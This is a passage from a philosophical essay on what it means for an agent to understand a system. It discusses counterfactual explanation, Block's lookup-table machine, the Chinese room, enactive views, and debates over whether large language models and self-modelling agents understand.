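Suppose a test followed an edited state through all of a network's later predictions, and every prediction was correct. The network would then contain a model and use it. Whether it also understood the system would depend partly on what understanding is.

According to one proposal, an agent understands a system to the extent that it carries something it can use to answer new questions about the system, including questions about changes that nobody has observed. Understanding then comes in degrees and doesn't depend on a feeling. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was only a psychological by-product of science and irrelevant to philosophy. That may be true of the feeling, but the proposal judges understanding by the agent's answers, which anyone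 can check.

### Questions about changes nobody has observed

The proposal draws on James Woodward's account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Woodward held that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It cites certain conditions and lets us work out how changing them would have changed the outcome. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle up by hand wouldn't keep the storm away, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

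Kepler's rules and Newton's law differ in the same way. Kepler found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. If we measure periods in years and distances in units of the Earth's distance, this is

T² = a³

A planet four times as far out as the Earth would take eight years to go round, so the rule answers questions about planets that nobody has seen. Newton's law gives, for any planet much lighter than its sun,

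T² = a³ / M

where M is the sun's mass as a multiple of our own sun's. The new symbol stands for something that could change. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law implies that the Earth would drop into a long ellipse, come within a third of its present distance from the sun, and complete each orbit in about 141 days. Kepler had ideas about what drives the planets, but the sun's mass doesn't appear in his rule, so the rule can't be used to answer the question.

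Newton's law has limits too, since it gets the slow turning of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds per century, an error that Einstein's theory corrected. On Woodward's account, each theory explains more than the last because it answers a wider range of questions. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly, but its predictions of force fitted no single law, so in this respect it was closer to Kepler than to Newton.

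Woodward was writing about explanations, and an explanation in an unread book gives nobody any understanding. The proposal therefore also requires the agent to have the model internally and be able to use it. Most objections to the proposal are about whether this addition is enough for understanding.

### A table of every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that gives good answers with very little internal processing. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

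The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other.

This is a good objection to any definition of understanding based only on answers. But Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and someone who thinks understanding requires a model can agree. They then have to explain what a model has that the machine lacks.

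Suppose moves in the corridor always succeed, and the robot has a list of where it would end up after every possible sequence of twenty commands from every cell. The list has about 5.2 million entries, while the transition table has ten. To predict the result of twenty-one commands, the robot would need another 10.5 million entries in the list, but it would only have to apply the table once more. If someone plans a barrier between cells 3 and 4, changing two entries in the table is enough to predict its effects before anyone builds it. In the list, every entry whose route crosses the barrier would need checking, and the list doesn't record the routes.

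According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Wilkenfeld's theory treats understanding as the compression of information. The transition table is a compressed version of the list. But Kepler's rules also compressed many observations into a few lines, and they can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun were heavier. So a compact summary isn't enough for understanding unless it also represents the things that might change.

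Block knew that his machine would be enormous. By one rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation would use a hundred of them, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts this but asks what a physically possible machine could do. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he starts from a physical estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits, and raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The number of possible conversations doubles with each extra bit of length, so even this much storage covers only about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so that is 140 words, or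 less than a minute of speech. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a later calculation that also allows for limits on communication and reduces the time to a few seconds.

A judge can't try every possible conversation with a machine, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often it replies sensibly. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. Shieber estimates that the chance of it replying sensibly in more than three quarters of a thousand randomly chosen conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷.

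This rules out pure memorisation, but a machine that hasn't memorised everything may still have no model. Block suggested combining a smaller table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. Good questions should expose many such tricks. Hanoch Ben-Yami goes further in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing against Block that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

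Block also described a machine that poses a harder problem for the proposal. It simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, including the effect of light from a screen on the eyes and the movement of the fingers as they type. It doesn't need an enormous table, since it solves the same equations repeatedly. It also contains a model in the strict sense, because its successive states match the person's. Block still thought it wasn't intelligent, writing that it only computes particle trajectories while the person does philosophy.

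However, the machine's model is of the person. If a judge asks about the tides, the machine calculates what the person would type, and any knowledge of the tides is in the simulated brain. So we have to ask whether a brain that exists only as a calculation can understand the tides.

### The Chinese room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a program can't understand something just by having a model of it. His main target was a kind of program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program answers no, although this isn't stated in the story. It can do this because it contains a description of what usually happens in restaurants, which is a simple sort of model.

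Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

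A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a response by the philosopher David Cole, who points out that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the reply won't describe Searle. Any understanding would belong to someone else, whose beliefs and memories come from the program. This weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't explain how the symbols come to be about anything.

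Others have therefore suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it learns about hamburgers by seeing and handling them. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a man passing symbols around is the wrong kind of link to the world, but said that other links might work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that nobody knows what the right links are.

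The tide predictions for Normandy help separate how a model produces predictions from what makes those predictions about a particular place. Arthur Doodson's machine calculated tide heights from a set of constants, and would have drawn the same curve for any place with the same constants. The curve was about the Normandy beaches because people had taken measurements there and the results went back to officers planning to land there.

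This fits the arguments of Newman and Putnam, who showed that a structure can match many different things. An agent's model needs a link to one particular target, through the observations that set the model's state and the actions the model guides. The robot has such a link to its corridor, but the man in the room has none that he knows of. Searle would say that the robot still lacks the causal powers of a brain. He calls it an empirical question which other materials might have those powers, but we can't test the robot for them without an account of what they are.

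### Seeing how a theory behaves

Lord Kelvin, who designed the tide predictor, said that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Quantum theory later made this test too narrow. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) proposed a broader one, that a theory must be intelligible to the scientists who use it. What makes a theory intelligible varies with the context and can change over time. One important factor is the scientists' skills, according to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

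De Regt's main criterion is that scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows the kinetic theory of gases can see that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

By this standard, an operator at Liverpool could have an excellent model of the tides without understanding them. Anyone who can follow the instructions can turn the handle and get next year's high waters. A person who knows how the lunar and solar oscillations combine can see, without turning the handle, that a larger solar oscillation would make the fortnightly changes greater. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* similarly argues that an oracle whose scientific predictions were always right would be extremely useful but would not satisfy scientists.

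A defender of the proposal can reply that seeing the consequences also takes a model, only a coarser one. The robot with charge for three attempts needed three successes to reach one post but only one to reach the other, so we can see at once that worse wheels would hurt the first plan more than the second. A program could represent this too, by recording only whether each quantity goes up or down when another changes. Such a model can't show that the better plan changes at a success rate of about 0.79, so the robot still needs its table for that.

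The coarse and detailed models support each other. The coarse one shows which changes matter and helps check the detailed one's results. It may also be better for explaining things to others, since Pesonen notes that too much accuracy can hinder understanding and communication. If understanding requires both kinds of model, having only one isn't enough, but what's missing is the other model.

This reply doesn't help people who use somebody else's model. A network that forecasts the weather might contain both a coarse and a detailed model of pressure and wind, and so meet de Regt's criterion in its own way. But the forecasters who read its output could still be in the same position as the operator at Liverpool.

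### Catching a ball without predicting it

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactive approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactive writers hold that thinking is something a living creature does as it deals with its surroundings. They believe understanding lies in skilled engagement with the world, not in an internal model of it.

A fielder running to catch a high ball is a good example. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball moves horizontally at speed u and stays in the air for a time T. After a time t its height is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has to travel a horizontal distance of u × (T − t). A fielder standing where the ball will land looks up at an angle whose tangent is the height divided by this distance:

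tan(angle) = g × t / (2u)

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if its rise slows, the ball will land in front. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed this out in 1968. A fielder can reach the ball by running so as to keep the rise steady, without predicting where the ball will land or knowing anything about g.

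It would be odd to deny that an expert fielder understands fly balls, but the fielder's method works only while watching one. The fielder can't use it to tell whether yesterday's ball would have cleared the fence in a lighter wind, or where a ball would land on the moon. Chapman needed a model of the ball's flight to work out why the method succeeds.

Skill and prediction are therefore different abilities, and people use the word "understanding" for both. Enactive writers are right that skill need not rest on prediction. The proposal is more convincing for absent or imagined systems, because the agent has nothing to engage with. Pesonen, who is sympathetic to action-based theories, observes that a complete rejection of inner representations has gained little support in research on higher cognition.

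### The dispute over language models

All of these arguments have returned in the debate over large language models. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers. Asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

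Mitchell and Krakauer warn that test scores can mislead. BERT, an earlier language model, scored almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that it relied on clues in the wording, such as the presence of "not". When they removed these clues, its score fell to about chance. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on compact concepts and causal models. They suggest that language models may have a different kind of understanding, based on vast numbers of statistical regularities and suited to different problems.

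Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul drew a related distinction between instrumental and worldly knowledge in *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024). They credit language models with instrumental knowledge, the ability to perform tasks by picking up on how the tasks are structured. People's worldly knowledge involves structured models of objects and causes. A language model may recover some worldly knowledge if doing so helps with enough tasks, but building a world model takes substantial resources, so they expect the language model to recover only as much as the tasks make worthwhile.

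Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024). They objected that Yildirim and Paul treat a language model as an agent rather than as a model that people use. They also denied that causal understanding could come from the ability to predict alone.

The first objection raises Minsky's question of who is using the model. A printed tide table holds a lot of information about the sea, but the harbour master is the one who knows when to sail. The comparison fits a language model that only completes text for a reader. It fits less well when a program runs the language model in a loop, uses its predictions to choose actions and revises them after failures, as some of the agents in the puzzle games did. Enactive writers could still object that such a system has no needs of its own, so nothing is at stake for it. A better model wouldn't answer that objection,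 because it is about having a life to protect.

The second objection is right about some kinds of prediction. A record of events, such as the operator's log in the corridor, may not reveal what would happen if someone changed an action. But text also contains reports of experiments, instructions, and arguments about what would have happened otherwise, so a network that predicts such text well may pick up causal information from people who did intervene. Tests are needed in each case to find out whether the network can use that information for a change no one has written about.

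Work inside networks has led some philosophers to a more detailed view. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), distinguish three levels:

- A network has conceptual understanding when it represents the many appearances of one thing in a unified way.
- It understands the state of the world when it connects such representations and keeps track of changes.
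- It has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

They add that a network may run such a mechanism alongside cruder shortcuts, which makes its understanding unlike ours. On this view, the question needn't have a single answer for a whole network. For instance, the taxi network trained on random walks seems to reach the second level for its map, although it sometimes fails to track its position.

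*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, published by a Shanghai team in 2026, addresses the relation between understanding and prediction by separating two uses of a world model. The first is to interpret the present situation, with prediction mainly a way to train the model. The second is to generate possible futures. A model can do well at one and badly at the other.

The team holds that, for physical systems, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. They want a model to represent what is happening and why, as well as predict what will happen next. They count a model as understanding a system when it identifies the system's hidden state, its causal structure, and the uncertainties that matter for an intervention. One can test all of these by asking what would happen after a change, so the disagreement with people who put prediction first is partly about which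 predictions matter.

The team also wants to get most of this knowledge from internet video, because no other source of physical data is as varied. This fits poorly with the team's emphasis on causes, because video seldom records why people chose one action over another. A model trained on it could therefore mispredict the effects of interventions in the same way as one fitted to the operator's log.

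### An agent's model of itself

Minsky also applied his account of models to questions an agent asks about itself, and used it to explain why people find the relation between mind and body confusing.

A person M has a model of the world, W\*. Since M is part of the world, W\* includes a model of M, called M\*. If someone asks M how tall he is, he can find the answer in M\*. To answer a broader question, such as what kind of thing he is, M has to give a general description of himself. Minsky argued that M can only do this by describing M\*, so he needs a further model, M\*\*, which is a model of M\*. This is not a paradox, because each inner model can be simpler than the one that contains it. A program can even contain a full description of itself and use it to calculate what it would do in an imagined case.

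Minsky thought that our models of ourselves have roughly two parts. One deals with the body as a physical object, which has a weight and can't pass through walls. The other deals with goals, meanings and social life. The parts overlap, but separating them is useful because physics is too remote from daily life to explain why a friend is angry. Chemistry remains a separate science for a similar reason, although quantum theory underlies it.

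When someone asks M about his nature, he answers using M\*\*, which represents M\* as having two parts, so he says that he has a mind as well as a body. If he tries to explain how the two are related, he becomes confused because the boundary between the parts is indistinct. Minsky gave a similar account of free will. People notice that some of their behaviour follows rules and some doesn't seem to. They dislike the idea that either rules or chance controls them, so they add a third part, the will. Nobody can say much about the will, because whenever people find a regularity in it, they move that regularity to the part with rules.

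Minsky concluded that intelligent machines would probably be as confused and stubborn about these matters as people are. He thought the strength of their convictions, like the strength of ours, would be evidence only about their models of themselves.

The robot shows how this could be true. Suppose it has one model of its wheels and battery, another of its goals and plans, and a third that describes the other two. When asked what it is, it says that it has two parts. It would give the same answer whether the models ran on one processor or two. By Bayes' rule, an answer that is equally likely in both cases shouldn't change our opinion about how many processors it has, however firmly the robot repeats it.

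But an answer that comes from a self-model can be evidence about the agent as well as the model. M's belief about his height comes from M\*, his model of himself, and it is good evidence of his height because he has measured himself. If the robot's self-model gives its moves a success rate of 0.8, and the robot learned that rate by counting its successful moves, its report is evidence about its wheels. A report is evidence about the agent whenever the agent would probably have formed a different model if the facts had been different.

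Minsky's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that we would divide ourselves into mind and body, and believe in free will, whatever we were really like. His explanation of the division is plausible, since it appeals to a practical advantage that would exist whether or not dualism were true. His explanation of free will depends on what he calls a conjecture, that children develop a strong defence against compulsion. If both explanations are right, these beliefs are not evidence for or against dualism.

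His argument is also harder to apply to a person's conviction that they have experiences. A person could be wrong about what the mind is made of, but many philosophers think nobody could be wrong about being in pain, because seeming to be in pain already is pain. Those who accept this will say the conviction is evidence about the person and not just about M\*. Those who follow Minsky will reply that M\*\* would also contain this claim of certainty. They would then have to explain how a model could produce the claim in a system that felt nothing.
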